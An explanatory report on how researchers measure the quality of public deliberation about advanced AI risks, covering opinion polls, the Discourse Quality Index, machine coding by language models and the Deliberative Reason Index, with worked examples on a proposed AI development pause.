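# Measuring and improving the quality of public deliberation about advanced AI risks

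## Public deliberation and the risks of advanced AI

Public deliberation is discussion in which ordinary people exchange and weigh reasons before they reach a view on a common question. Political scientists began to study it seriously in the 1990s, and public authorities have since used it on matters as different as Ireland's abortion law and a Chinese township's choice of building projects. Advanced AI is a harder subject than most. Specialists disagree about its risks, so we cannot judge how well a group of non-specialists has reasoned just by comparing its conclusions with the experts'. That judgment requires other standards, and there are several competing ones.

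In *Deliberative Democracy*, the introduction to a standard handbook of the field, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) define deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests". They kept the definition minimal so that "bad deliberation" would not be a contradiction in terms. Under this definition deliberation can vary in quality, which gives researchers something to measure.

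Ideas of what makes deliberation good have changed. Early theorists such as Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen stressed reasoned argument aimed at consensus. According to Bächtiger and colleagues, later theorists widened "reasons" to "relevant considerations", which include personal testimony and emotion, and accepted that when interests conflict, a discussion may succeed by clarifying the conflict. They also replaced the ideal of equal influence with equal opportunity to influence, because equal influence would give bad arguments as much weight as good ones. Mutual respect and freedom from coercion remained ideals. On the later view, a group that ends up divided over whether to halt AI development may still have deliberated well, provided its members understand what divides them.

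### Polls, consultations, debates and persuasion

*Strategies of Public Consultation* (Fishkin, 2006) classifies ways of consulting the public by who takes part and by whether their opinion is "raw" or "refined". Opinion counts as refined when people have encountered a wide range of competing views, sincere arguments for them, and reasonably accurate information.

| | Self-selected people | Non-random sample | Random sample | Everyone |
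|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw opinion | Phone-in and website polls | Some opinion polls | Most opinion polls | Referendums |
| Refined opinion | Discussion groups | Citizens' juries | Deliberative polls | "Deliberation Day", a proposed day of discussion for all voters |

An ordinary opinion poll with a random sample represents the public well but doesn't require respondents to think about the issue. The Council of Europe defines consultation as gathering qualitative information to modify or confirm a measure that an authority has proposed. When a consultation is open to anyone, the people who answer are those with strong feelings or an organisation behind them. When *Time* magazine invited votes for the person of the century, Turks organised and put Atatürk far ahead in every category. An open call for comments on an AI bill faces the same risk, since developers and campaign groups have the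 strongest motives to reply.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes deliberation from debate, bargaining, and dialogue. Debate, like deliberation, involves exchanging arguments, but the speakers aim to win. In bargaining, people trade concessions, and in dialogue, they seek understanding without making a decision.

Persuasion is the hardest related concept to distinguish from deliberation, because people persuade one another when they deliberate. Classic accounts of deliberation, as Bächtiger and Beste summarise them, require people to seek a sincere understanding of others and not merely pursue their own goals, whereas a persuader may have settled on a conclusion in advance and be unwilling to give it up. A persuader can also mislead people without saying anything false. Fishkin gives the example of campaigners for "clean coal" whose comparison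 with dirty coal was accurate but left out natural gas and renewables. A developer would be doing much the same if it advertised its new model as safer than its last one without saying whether either was safe enough to release.

### The risks and why they are hard to judge

Advanced AI risks are severe harms from highly capable AI systems. They include catastrophic misuse (such as using a model to help make a biological weapon), loss of human control over the systems, and human extinction. The term excludes everyday harms such as biased hiring software, though people answering a question about "AI risk" may well have them in mind.

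Experts disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for research that underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that it could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. A lay group usually copes with a technical subject by deferring to specialists, but here it has to ask why the specialists differ, which is much harder.

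The evidence also goes out of date within months. A briefing booklet that describes the best models in January may mislead a panel that meets in the autumn, and conclusions about what AI systems cannot yet do are soon outdated. AI companies hold much of the newest evidence because they test their own models and decide how much to publish. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies for some of what they most need to know. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though that figure covers businesses in general, not AI companies specifically.

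There are also no past cases from which to estimate how often advanced AI escapes control with catastrophic results. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have strongly influenced public views on regulation. People could learn something from reactor accidents, but if advanced AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

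### Three questions in one

Discussions of AI risk mix three kinds of question: forecasting (what will happen), risk tolerance (how much risk is acceptable, to whom and for what benefit), and policy (what should be done). Expertise helps with forecasting but gives no special standing on risk tolerance, where an engineer's willingness to accept risk counts for no more than a bus driver's. Some forecasts can also be checked later against events. Policy depends on both forecasts and risk tolerance, and on practical matters such as whether anyone can enforce a rule.

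One proposal under debate is to slow frontier development, the building of the most capable models. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier companies want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists it for fear that China would gain an advantage. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, four members of a panel discuss a law that would make American developers pause for two years.

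Ana thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 2% without the law and 1.5% with it. She supports the law because she thinks reducing the risk by half a percentage point is worth a two-year delay in new medicines and higher incomes. Ben accepts both of her figures but opposes the law because he gives more weight to the patients who would wait. Chris is as cautious as Ana, but he opposes the law because he expects it to let less careful developers abroad take the lead, raising the risk to 2.5%. Dana agrees with Ana about the figures and about how much risk is tolerable, but still votes against the law because she thinks compulsory outside testing would reduce the risk by the same amount with less delay.

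A simple formula separates Ana from Ben and Chris. If p₀ is the risk without the law, p₁ the risk with it, L the badness of a catastrophe and C the cost of delay, the law is better than doing nothing when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

With a drop of half a percentage point, that holds only for someone who rates a catastrophe as more than 200 times as bad as the delay, as Ana does but Ben does not. For Chris the left side is negative, so he would not support the law at any value of L. Using the formula also assumes that benefits can justify imposing a risk of this size on others, while some people hold that no benefit can. The formula leaves out Dana's objection because it compares the law only with doing nothing, and she has a third option.

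A poll would record the same answer from Ben, Chris and Dana, but their differences matter a great deal in a discussion, because good evidence about foreign developers could change Chris's mind and should not change Ben's.

Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, whether government or firms took charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features, though in China it was not statistically significant. People who saw AI as riskier leaned further towards safety. The study randomised the proposals but not people's perceptions of risk, so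 it cannot establish that fear of AI causes the preference for safety.

Public deliberation suits some questions about advanced AI better than others. Chwalisz's 2020 OECD study, *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, concludes that deliberation works well for dilemmas about values, complex trade-offs and long-term problems that electoral cycles neglect. Advanced AI has all of these features. But the study also warns against using deliberation for urgent decisions, national security issues and yes-or-no questions, and "should we slow down, given China?" can be all three. Organisers should therefore choose the question carefully. "Under what conditions should development slow, and who should decide that they have been met?" gives a panel far more to discuss.

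### Public opinion in late 2026

Many Americans are already worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted between September 24 and 28, 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was roughly right. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders add that about as many wanted the government to protect workers, so the 64% may not all have been thinking of catastrophe.

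Because a single survey's result might depend on its wording, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. The size of the gap still depended on the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in the middle. In Quinnipiac University's, 55% said AI would do more harm than good and 34% said it would do more good than harm. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited respondents has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports more positive views internationally, with positive feelings outnumbering negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup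 polled.

A separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That reading is reasonable, but the poll doesn't measure how likely people think the threat is. One person may be "somewhat concerned" about a one-in-a-thousand chance and another about a one-in-three chance, and they ought to disagree about many policies.

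A well-justified view rests on relevant reasons tested against objections, fits its holder's values, and agrees with the facts where they can be checked. Some poll answers meet that description, but nobody can tell which. Fishkin's *Nation in a Room* gives reasons to expect that many do not. One person's opinion among millions has almost no effect, so most people sensibly spend little time on complex policy, a habit the economist Anthony Downs called "rational ignorance". GovAI's review of existing surveys, *What does the public think about AI?*, finds that awareness of AI and familiarity with it remain uneven. People also tend to discuss politics with those who already agree with them, so they seldom hear the best objections to their views.

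Polls sometimes record opinions that people hardly hold. When the researcher George Bishop asked Americans about the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", many gave an opinion. *The Washington Post* later told half of a sample that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and the other half that the Republican Congress did. Fishkin writes that people based their answers on these party cues. Party cues may also affect answers about AI. Democrats and Republicans differ by only 7 points in Pew's measure of general concern (56% against 49%), but by 22 points on whether development is too fast (76% against 54%), the question on which the president has taken a public stand. Other explanations are possible, and nobody has tested whether party cues cause the difference.

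Better information can reverse a majority. Fishkin reports that before a 2003 deliberative poll on American foreign policy, 19% of participants knew that foreign aid took 1% of the federal budget or less, and most wanted to cut aid. Afterwards, 64% knew, and most wanted to increase it. The majority for caution about AI might well remain after deliberation, since no single fact about AI is as easy to look up as foreign aid's share of the budget.

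Some people doubt that the exercise is worth much. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that identity and party loyalty drive voting far more than opinions on issues do. Bächtiger and colleagues reply that experiments in deliberation are meant to find out how politics could work better, and need not copy how it works now. That reply is sound, but it leaves open whether a few hundred well-briefed people can change what everyone else thinks or what governments do.

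### Who takes part, and in what format

Most organised deliberation relies on a mini-public, a small group chosen by lottery to resemble a population and given the time and information to deliberate. This random selection usually has two stages. According to the OECD, the authority first invites a very large number of people at random. Organisers then hold a second lottery among those who volunteer, and balance the result so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and sex.

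Volunteering reintroduces some self-selection, because people who already fear AI may be more willing to spend a weekend discussing it. Balancing the group by age and sex does not correct this. Organisers can also balance by attitude, or they can survey people before inviting them, as Fishkin does, and then compare those who attend with those who don't.

Small panels can also miss minority views entirely. In the United States, 8% of people think AI is developing too slowly. If organisers draw n people purely at random, the chance that none of them holds this view is 0.92ⁿ. That is 37% for a panel of 12 and 22% for a panel of 18, the sizes Fishkin calls typical of citizens' juries, and about one in 4,000 for a group of 100. A small jury could easily spend days discussing a slowdown without any member who would have opposed it from the start.

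The discussion also needs a facilitator, a neutral person or program that runs it without taking part in the argument. A good facilitator encourages quiet members to speak and stops anyone from dominating.

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days, hears from experts and writes recommendations. A smaller one is often called a citizens' jury. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they deliberate, and ideally also surveys a control group that doesn't deliberate. National deliberative polls bring together 300 to 500 people for a long weekend, alternating between small-group discussions and sessions where the whole group questions experts.

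The remaining formats do not require a meeting. An argument map is a diagram that shows claims and the reasons for and against each. In a moderated forum, usually online, people post and reply under a facilitator's rules. In AI-mediated discussion, an AI system moderates, summarises or drafts statements for human participants. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that the system should support human reasoning without replacing it, so that participants reach the conclusions themselves.

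### Four standards of quality

Researchers judge the result by standards that measure different things. The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) measures whether people take part, justify their claims, show respect and look for constructive solutions. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether members of a group who reason alike also prefer similar policies, and whether those who reason differently prefer different ones. Researchers who use the standard of informed opinion examine whether people have learned the relevant facts and arguments, and how their views change when they do. Those who use the standard of accuracy check whether people's forecasts come true as often as their stated probabilities imply.

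A group can do well by one standard and badly by another. Its members may make polite, well-argued speeches based on a false belief about what current models can do, or one of them may forecast very well without ever having listened to anyone. Accuracy applies only to forecasts, and none of the four standards can be used to decide whether Ana or Ben has the right tolerance for risk. The scores also have no pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, observe that empirical research had produced no threshold between high and low quality, so they used a best-practice case as the yardstick for the others.

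## Quality as the way people argue: the Discourse Quality Index

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) judges deliberation by how people argue. Coders assess conduct, such as whether speakers give reasons and how they treat opponents, not whether the conclusion is right. The idea comes from Jürgen Habermas. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) summarise his starting point in *Measuring Political Deliberation*: a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the bad side effects. That acceptance can't be imposed, so people have to reach it by offering reasons to one another and criticising them. On this view, a rule on AI that a ministry pushed through without argument would not be valid, even if it were wise.

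Steenbergen and colleagues drew six requirements from Habermas's work. Everyone should be free to take part, and speakers should justify their claims, consider the common good, respect one another, try to reach agreement, and mean what they say. The index covers all of these except sincerity. To judge sincerity, a coder would have to compare a speaker's stated preferences with private ones that no transcript shows, so a lobbyist who hides his motives can score as well as anyone else.

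### The categories

Coders divide a debate into speeches and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be decided. They do not score clarifying questions or off-topic remarks. They code each speech that contains a demand in seven categories, three of which concern respect.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision interrupts the speech; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
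| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: appeal to a group's interests; 1: neutral; 2a: appeal to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeal to helping the least advantaged |
| Respect toward groups the policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: neither negative nor positive; 2: at least one positive statement |
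| Respect toward other people's demands | 0, 1 and 2, as for groups |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but degrades them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2: offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

The standard for *participation* is low. Speakers still get a 1 if they lose the floor because their time is up, or if they are heckled and don't complain.

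*Level of justification* depends on whether the speaker connects the reason to the demand. The link can be implicit if everyone present would understand it. In one debate that Steenbergen and colleagues coded, a British MP argued for taxing men and women separately on the grounds that it would help abused women find the courage to leave home, which scored a 2. Another MP suggested that parents who did not have to show receipts might spend their childcare allowance on washing machines. This scored only a 1 because she offered no argument or evidence that parents would do so.

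Coders can give one speech several codes for *content of justification*, since a speaker can appeal to both a group's interests and the common good.

In the *respect* categories, positive remarks outweigh negative ones. A speaker who praises one aspect of a counterargument gets a 3 even after attacking the rest of it. Harriet Harman, then a government minister, got a 3 for replying that her opponent "raises an important issue" that was under review. She may have said this out of parliamentary habit rather than respect.

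*Constructive politics* rewards attempts at compromise, whether or not anyone accepts them.

### Two speeches on a pause

Suppose the panel from the earlier example is still discussing the two-year pause for American developers. Chris has just objected that less careful developers abroad would take the lead. Two new members, Erin and Femi, speak in favour of the law.

Erin: "This law should pass. These companies have to stop training bigger models, and they have to stop this year."

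Femi: "I support the pause. Developers release these models without testing them for dangerous uses. Two years would give independent laboratories time to build the tests, so fewer dangerous models would get out and the whole country would be safer. The pause would also let Congress write permanent rules before the next models arrive, and companies find it easier to follow rules they know about before they start building. Chris has a good point about developers abroad, so I would add a clause that ends the pause early if they start to catch up."

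| Category | Erin | Femi | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 | Nobody interrupts either of them |
| Level of justification | 0 | 3 | Erin gives no reason; Femi gives two complete ones |
| Content of justification | 1 | 2a | Femi appeals to the safety of the whole country |
| Respect toward groups | 1 | 1 | Neither praises or insults the people the law would help |
| Respect toward demands | 1 | 1 | Neither comments on Chris's demand to reject the law |
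| Respect toward counterarguments | 0 | 3 | Erin ignores Chris's objection; Femi calls it a good point |
| Constructive politics | 0 | 2 | Femi proposes an amendment to the law itself |

Steenbergen and colleagues built their simplest index by adding the scores for level of justification and respect toward groups, plus one point for any appeal to the common good, for a maximum of 6. Erin scores 1 and Femi scores 5.

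### The House of Commons test

To test whether different coders would agree, two of the index's creators, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, separately coded a five-hour House of Commons debate on women's issues from February 1998. They found 56 speeches with demands and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments (91.5%). On the simplest index, the speeches averaged 3.98 and ranged from 1 to 6, so Erin's score would have matched the lowest and Femi's would have been above average.

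The 91.5% agreement rate slightly overstates how reliable the index is. All the speakers could take part normally, all referred to group interests, and none offered a compromise, so the coders had almost nothing to disagree about in a third of their judgments. They agreed on 87% of the remaining 336.

Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

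where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For respect toward counterarguments, the coders agreed on 89% of speeches, but since few speeches faced a counterargument, they would have agreed on about 76% by chance, and κ was only 0.56. It was 0.62 for level of justification, 0.75 for respect toward groups and 0.84 for respect toward demands. These are good results for such subtle judgments. But both coders had helped to write the rules, and they coded a single debate, so the test shows what the index can achieve in expert hands and not what a newly trained team would get.

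Higher scores in one category also didn't always go with higher scores in the others. Among the nine speeches that the coders could score on every kind of respect, those with more respect toward other people's demands had lower scores in other categories. Nine speeches are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason for caution about adding up all seven categories.

### Revisions and rivals

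Later researchers have added, dropped and rewritten categories to suit their material. *Discourse Quality in Deliberative Citizen Forums* (Himmelroos, 2017) adapted the index for ordinary citizens. It kept the level and content of justification, reduced respect to a single yes-or-no category, and added reciprocity, which measures whether speakers connect their demands to what others have said. Himmelroos applied this version to a 2006 Finnish forum on whether to build a sixth nuclear power plant. Of 1,189 arguments, 42% contained at least one complete justification, 7% appealed to the common good and 6% were disrespectful. Most demands were linked in some way to other people's opinions, but only 10% considered a counterargument.

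Himmelroos found that his four categories measured two different things. Level and content of justification went together, as did respect and reciprocity. People can therefore be good at making arguments and poor at considering other people's, and a single total score would hide that difference.

An average DQI score also doesn't measure how equally people take part, because it rates only the speeches they make. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists equality of opportunity as one of four core dimensions of deliberation, along with rationality, interactivity and civility. In the Finnish forum, the most active participant made more than 50 arguments, while five people made none. Men made about 50% more arguments than women, and the most educated made about 50% more than the least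 educated, though their arguments were no better.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley's 2007 coding scheme records where claims come from and how speakers respond to one another. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had a language model derive a codebook from her article and other academic work. In the categories attributed partly to her, coders record whether a speaker relies on official documents, outside experts, the news media, personal experience or no source at all. They also distinguish replies that only address an earlier speaker from those that take up the speaker's argument, and they give credit for genuine questions, which the DQI leaves out. Sources matter a great deal in deliberation about AI because a claim about a model's safety may come from the company that sells the model.

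Scudder (2022) objects in *Measuring Democratic Listening* that researchers have used responding as a stand-in for listening, so the usual measures treat someone who listens carefully but says nothing like someone who wasn't listening. Her Listening Quality Index combines existing and new measures in a strict order of priority, an idea she takes from the philosopher John Rawls. A discussion that fails a more basic requirement cannot make up for it by doing well on a less basic one. But listening happens inside people's heads, so her index still has to infer it from behaviour.

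### What counts as a good score

The political theorist John Dryzek complained in 2007 that the DQI could not establish whether any of the debates was good enough: "The index is just a comparative measure." A pass mark would need a rule such as "at least half the speeches must contain a complete justification", and no theory of deliberation specifies that number. Instead of a pass mark, Bächtiger and Lindell used a best-practice case, a Swiss parliamentary committee that met behind closed doors in the 1990s to write a constitutional article on languages. They gave separate figures for four sessions that independent coders had judged close to the ideal. They compared the committee with parliamentary debates in four countries and with Europolis, a deliberative poll on migration that brought citizens from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009.

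| Share of speeches (%) | Swiss committee, four best sessions | Swiss committee, all sessions | Parliaments in four countries | Europolis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more complete justifications | 68 | 53 | 39 | 10 |
| Appeal to the common good | 31 | 22 | 15 | 16 |
| Explicit respect | 39 | 26 | 12 | 16 |
| Disrespect | 7 | 10 | 24 | 4 |

The citizens at Europolis gave far fewer full justifications than the politicians did, but they were rude much less often. Bächtiger and Lindell accept that citizens can't be expected to argue like professionals who have staff and time.

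A benchmark like this is better than none, but the Swiss committee is the wrong one for a panel on AI. Its members were politicians working in private on a subject that divided them little, and they wanted a solution that every language group could accept. A citizens' panel on pausing AI could score well below them and still have deliberated well. The Finnish nuclear forum is a closer match, since ordinary people there discussed a contested and technical risk. Comparisons also require different researchers to code speeches in the same way, which they may not do. Himmelroos reports that 60% of Europolis speeches had at least one complete justification, while Bächtiger and Lindell's figures add up to 42%, although both papers cover 13 discussion groups from the same event.

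### Scoring by machine

*Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley 2024) reports that coding one debate by hand can take several weeks. That rules out hand coding for a national consultation with thousands of contributions, so researchers have tried to automate the coding. AQuA, a 2024 system, uses an older kind of language model, trained on German online comments, to score a text on 20 indicators and combine the scores into one number. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu 2026) objects that a single number loses the differences between categories, the same problem Himmelroos found with adding up the DQI.

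Newer studies give the written coding rules to a general-purpose language model. Bosley tested several models on about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress that experts had already coded, and reports that the models performed comparably to human coders. Showing the models examples of coded speeches reduced their errors in most categories, but examples beyond the first 25 to 50 helped little.

In a bachelor's thesis, Liu had four models score 200 extracts from House of Commons debates on public safety and compared the results with those of two trained human coders. The models agreed with the lead coder almost exactly as well as the second coder did, but that is a low bar because the two coders often disagreed. For example, the lead coder gave the top score for handling counterarguments to 47.5% of the extracts, while the second coder gave it to 1%.

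The choice of statistic also affects how reliable the coding appears. Liu had planned to use kappa but switched to AC1, which is less distorted when most texts receive the same code. For level of justification, the two coders' AC1 was 0.78, which sounds strong, but their kappa was 0.12, barely better than chance. The figures differ because the coders mostly agreed about which speeches were ordinary but seldom agreed about which ones stood out. Judging whether one panel argued better than another requires agreement about the speeches that stand out.

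Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used a language model to score 391 online group discussions of American policy, measuring engagement instead of participation. They checked the model's scores against the consensus of three paid online raters on 89 relevant messages. Shizgal and colleagues compared six language models with one another, using transcripts of 100 Israeli parliamentary committee meetings.

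| Category | Steenbergen and colleagues: two humans (κ) | Li and colleagues: model and humans (correlation) | Liu: models and lead coder (AC1, with κ in brackets) | Shizgal and colleagues: six models (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation or engagement | No variation | 0.57 | – | – |
| Level of justification | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.08 (lowest) |
| Content of justification | 0.78 for the main common-good code | 0.31 | – | – |
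| Respect toward groups | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.60 (highest) |
| Respect toward demands | 0.84 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 (0.10) | – |
| Constructive politics | No variation | 0.63 | – | – |

The columns use different statistics (α, like κ, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), so scores can be safely compared only within a column. Even so, no category is reliable everywhere. Level of justification was the model's best category in Li and colleagues' study and the worst in Shizgal and colleagues'. Text length probably explains much of this difference. Li and colleagues scored single chat messages, while Shizgal and colleagues scored passages of up to 1,500 words in which several people might speak, some with good reasons and some with none. For respect toward groups, Li and colleagues' model and the human raters gave the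 same code to 73% of messages, but the near-zero correlation shows that they disagreed about which messages were more respectful.

Respect toward counterarguments had the lowest kappa in the original test, and in Liu's study neither people nor models could apply it consistently. This is worrying because a well-justified view has to withstand objections, so this category matters most for judging a discussion of AI risk.

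Automated scores are safer for comparing groups than for grading individuals, because averaging makes them more consistent. When Li and colleagues had a second model rescore everything, the two models' totals correlated at 0.77 for single messages and 0.88 for whole groups. However, the study compared automated scores with human ones only for single messages.

### Well-argued speeches with false premises

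Femi's speech scored 5 out of 6, but one of its two reasons starts from a false statement. AI companies do test their models for dangerous uses. If Femi had said instead that outsiders cannot check the companies' tests, the argument would have been much better. The score would still have been 5, because in the version of the instructions that Shizgal and colleagues adapted from the original, coders judge whether a justification is complete, not whether it is true or persuasive. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves out the substance of arguments, and suggest that coders keep notes on it.

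The index also doesn't measure whether speakers leave out relevant considerations. Femi says nothing about patients who would wait longer for new medicines. Under the 2003 rules, this omission doesn't lower Femi's score unless someone has raised the point, because coders score respect toward counterarguments only when someone has raised one or the speaker anticipates one. A panel whose members all favour a pause could therefore avoid low marks in that category by never hearing an objection. Li and colleagues changed the rule so that a message gets a 0 if it responds to no counterargument, even when nobody has offered one. This change penalises one-sided talk but doesn't identify which considerations are missing.

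The index may even discourage people from admitting what they don't know. In Li and colleagues' study, some participants wrote down or talked through their views before their discussions, and some of them admitted that they did not know enough about the policy. Those who admitted this went on to score slightly lower on level of justification and no better overall, though the analysis was exploratory. Asking what current models can do helps the group, but it doesn't raise a person's DQI score.

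One defence of the index is that Femi's false premise is out in the open, where anyone who knows better can correct it, while Erin has offered nothing to correct. If the members also listen to counterarguments, the correction has a good chance of being heard. I find this defence persuasive when somebody in the room is likely to know the facts. On advanced AI, that is often unlikely, because the companies hold much of the evidence and the invited experts may disagree about the rest. A good score for conduct also doesn't require human participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes groups of language models that scored about as well as the Europolis citizens on AQuA.

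*Advancing Deliberative Discourse Measurement* tries to look beyond single speeches by combining the DQI with abstract argumentation, a formal method from computer science. The method represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another, and works out which of them can be defended. It would show whether anyone had answered Chris's objection, which a score for how politely people treated the objection does not. But an argument that nobody attacks counts as defended, so the method would accept Femi's false premise unless another member knew enough to challenge it.

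## Quality as agreement between reasons and preferences: the Deliberative Reason Index

A panel member can give excellent reasons in a discussion and then support a policy that has little to do with them. The DQI cannot detect this because it covers only what people say. The DRI uses only surveys that the members answer privately before and after they deliberate.

### Meta-consensus

The index builds on the idea of meta-consensus, which is agreement on which considerations (the beliefs and values that bear on a choice) matter and what they imply, without agreement on the conclusion. Dryzek and fellow political theorist Simon Niemeyer proposed this goal in the 2000s, after critics had attacked full consensus as unrealistic and a source of pressure on minorities. Flechtner (2025) explains in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* that a group can have meta-consensus about which values are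 legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options deserve a hearing.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about the two-year pause. They have meta-consensus if Ana accepts that a longer wait for new medicines counts against the pause and Ben accepts that a lower risk of catastrophe counts in its favour. Each can then see how the other's priorities lead to the other's vote.

*Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019) describes this as a "shared rationale", a network of if-then links between considerations and preferences. Members may never put these links into words, so researchers must infer them from survey answers. If a group shares a rationale, any two members should agree about policies to about the same degree that they agree about considerations. The DRI measures this property, which *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) calls intersubjective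 consistency.

### Calculating the index

Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate, on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". They then rank a set of policies, usually fewer than ten. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, the statements were about topics such as coral reefs, tourism and access to remote areas. The five policies ranged from paving the road to closing it.

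Researchers compute two correlations for every pair of participants, one between their ratings of the statements and one between their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, 0 means that their orders are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. The gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign, is the pair's inconsistency. The group's score is

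DRI = 1 − 2 × (mean gap).

The mean covers all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a group of n people, or 66 pairs for the 12 Daintree jurors. A score of 1 means there are no gaps, and a score of 0 means the average gap is 0.5.

The index also has a geometric form. Researchers plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on policies on the other, and measure its distance from the diagonal where the two are equal. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, writes the score as (λ − 2d)/λ, where d is the mean of these distances and λ is a scaling constant. Since each distance is the gap between the two agreement values divided by √2, this matches the simpler formula when λ = √2/2. That value also reproduces the scores Veri reports for simulated random answers.

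*The Deliberative Deficit* gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but scores can fall below −1 in extreme cases. Suppose three people agree on the rating of every statement but rank three policies in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each pair's ratings correlate at 1 and their rankings at −0.5, so every gap is 1.5 and the score is −2.

### An example with three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chris rate 30 statements about AI and rank five policies: a two-year pause, compulsory outside testing, an international treaty, legal liability for developers, and no new rules. All the numbers here are invented.

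Ana ranks the policies in the order just given. Chris's ranking is the same except that he puts the pause last instead of first, because he expects foreign developers to take the lead. That one difference lowers the correlation between their rankings to 0, although they agree on many of the statements. Ben's order is liability, testing, no new rules, treaty, pause.

| Pair | Ratings before | Rankings before | Gap before | Ratings after | Rankings after | Gap after |
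|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Chris | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chris | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Before the discussion, the mean gap is 0.3, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. An expert then convinces Chris that foreign developers could not catch up within two years, and he moves the pause up to third place, behind testing and the treaty. The mean gap falls to 0.1, and the DRI rises to 0.8.

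The score doubles without any consensus. Ana and Ben rank the policies as differently as before, and Ben and Chris disagree more than they did at the start.

The example also shows a weakness of the index, which gives all 30 statements equal weight. Chris's first ranking made sense given what he believed about foreign developers, but it lowered the score because he and Ana differed on only a few statements. Disputes about AI often depend on one or two beliefs, and in such cases a low DRI does not prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

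### Results from 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, on subjects including energy, biobanks and genome editing. Seventeen consisted of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders, people with a direct interest in the issue. The score rose in 16 of the 19. The Daintree jury's score rose the most, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigns had divided them over what to do.

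Across all the forums, individual scores were 0.113 higher after deliberation than before, on a scale that in practice runs from about 0 to 1. Age, gender and education made no clear difference. The study also examined three features that organisers can plan for:

- *Group building* means activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together. It has five levels. At level 1 there is almost none, at level 3 organisers brief participants on how to behave, and at level 4 participants work out their own rules. Level 5 adds mental exercises such as mindfulness.
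- *Complexity* runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how broad the task is, how technical it is, and whether the issue is local or international.
- *Expected policy impact* also has five levels, from a pure research exercise to a decision that the authorities will carry out directly.

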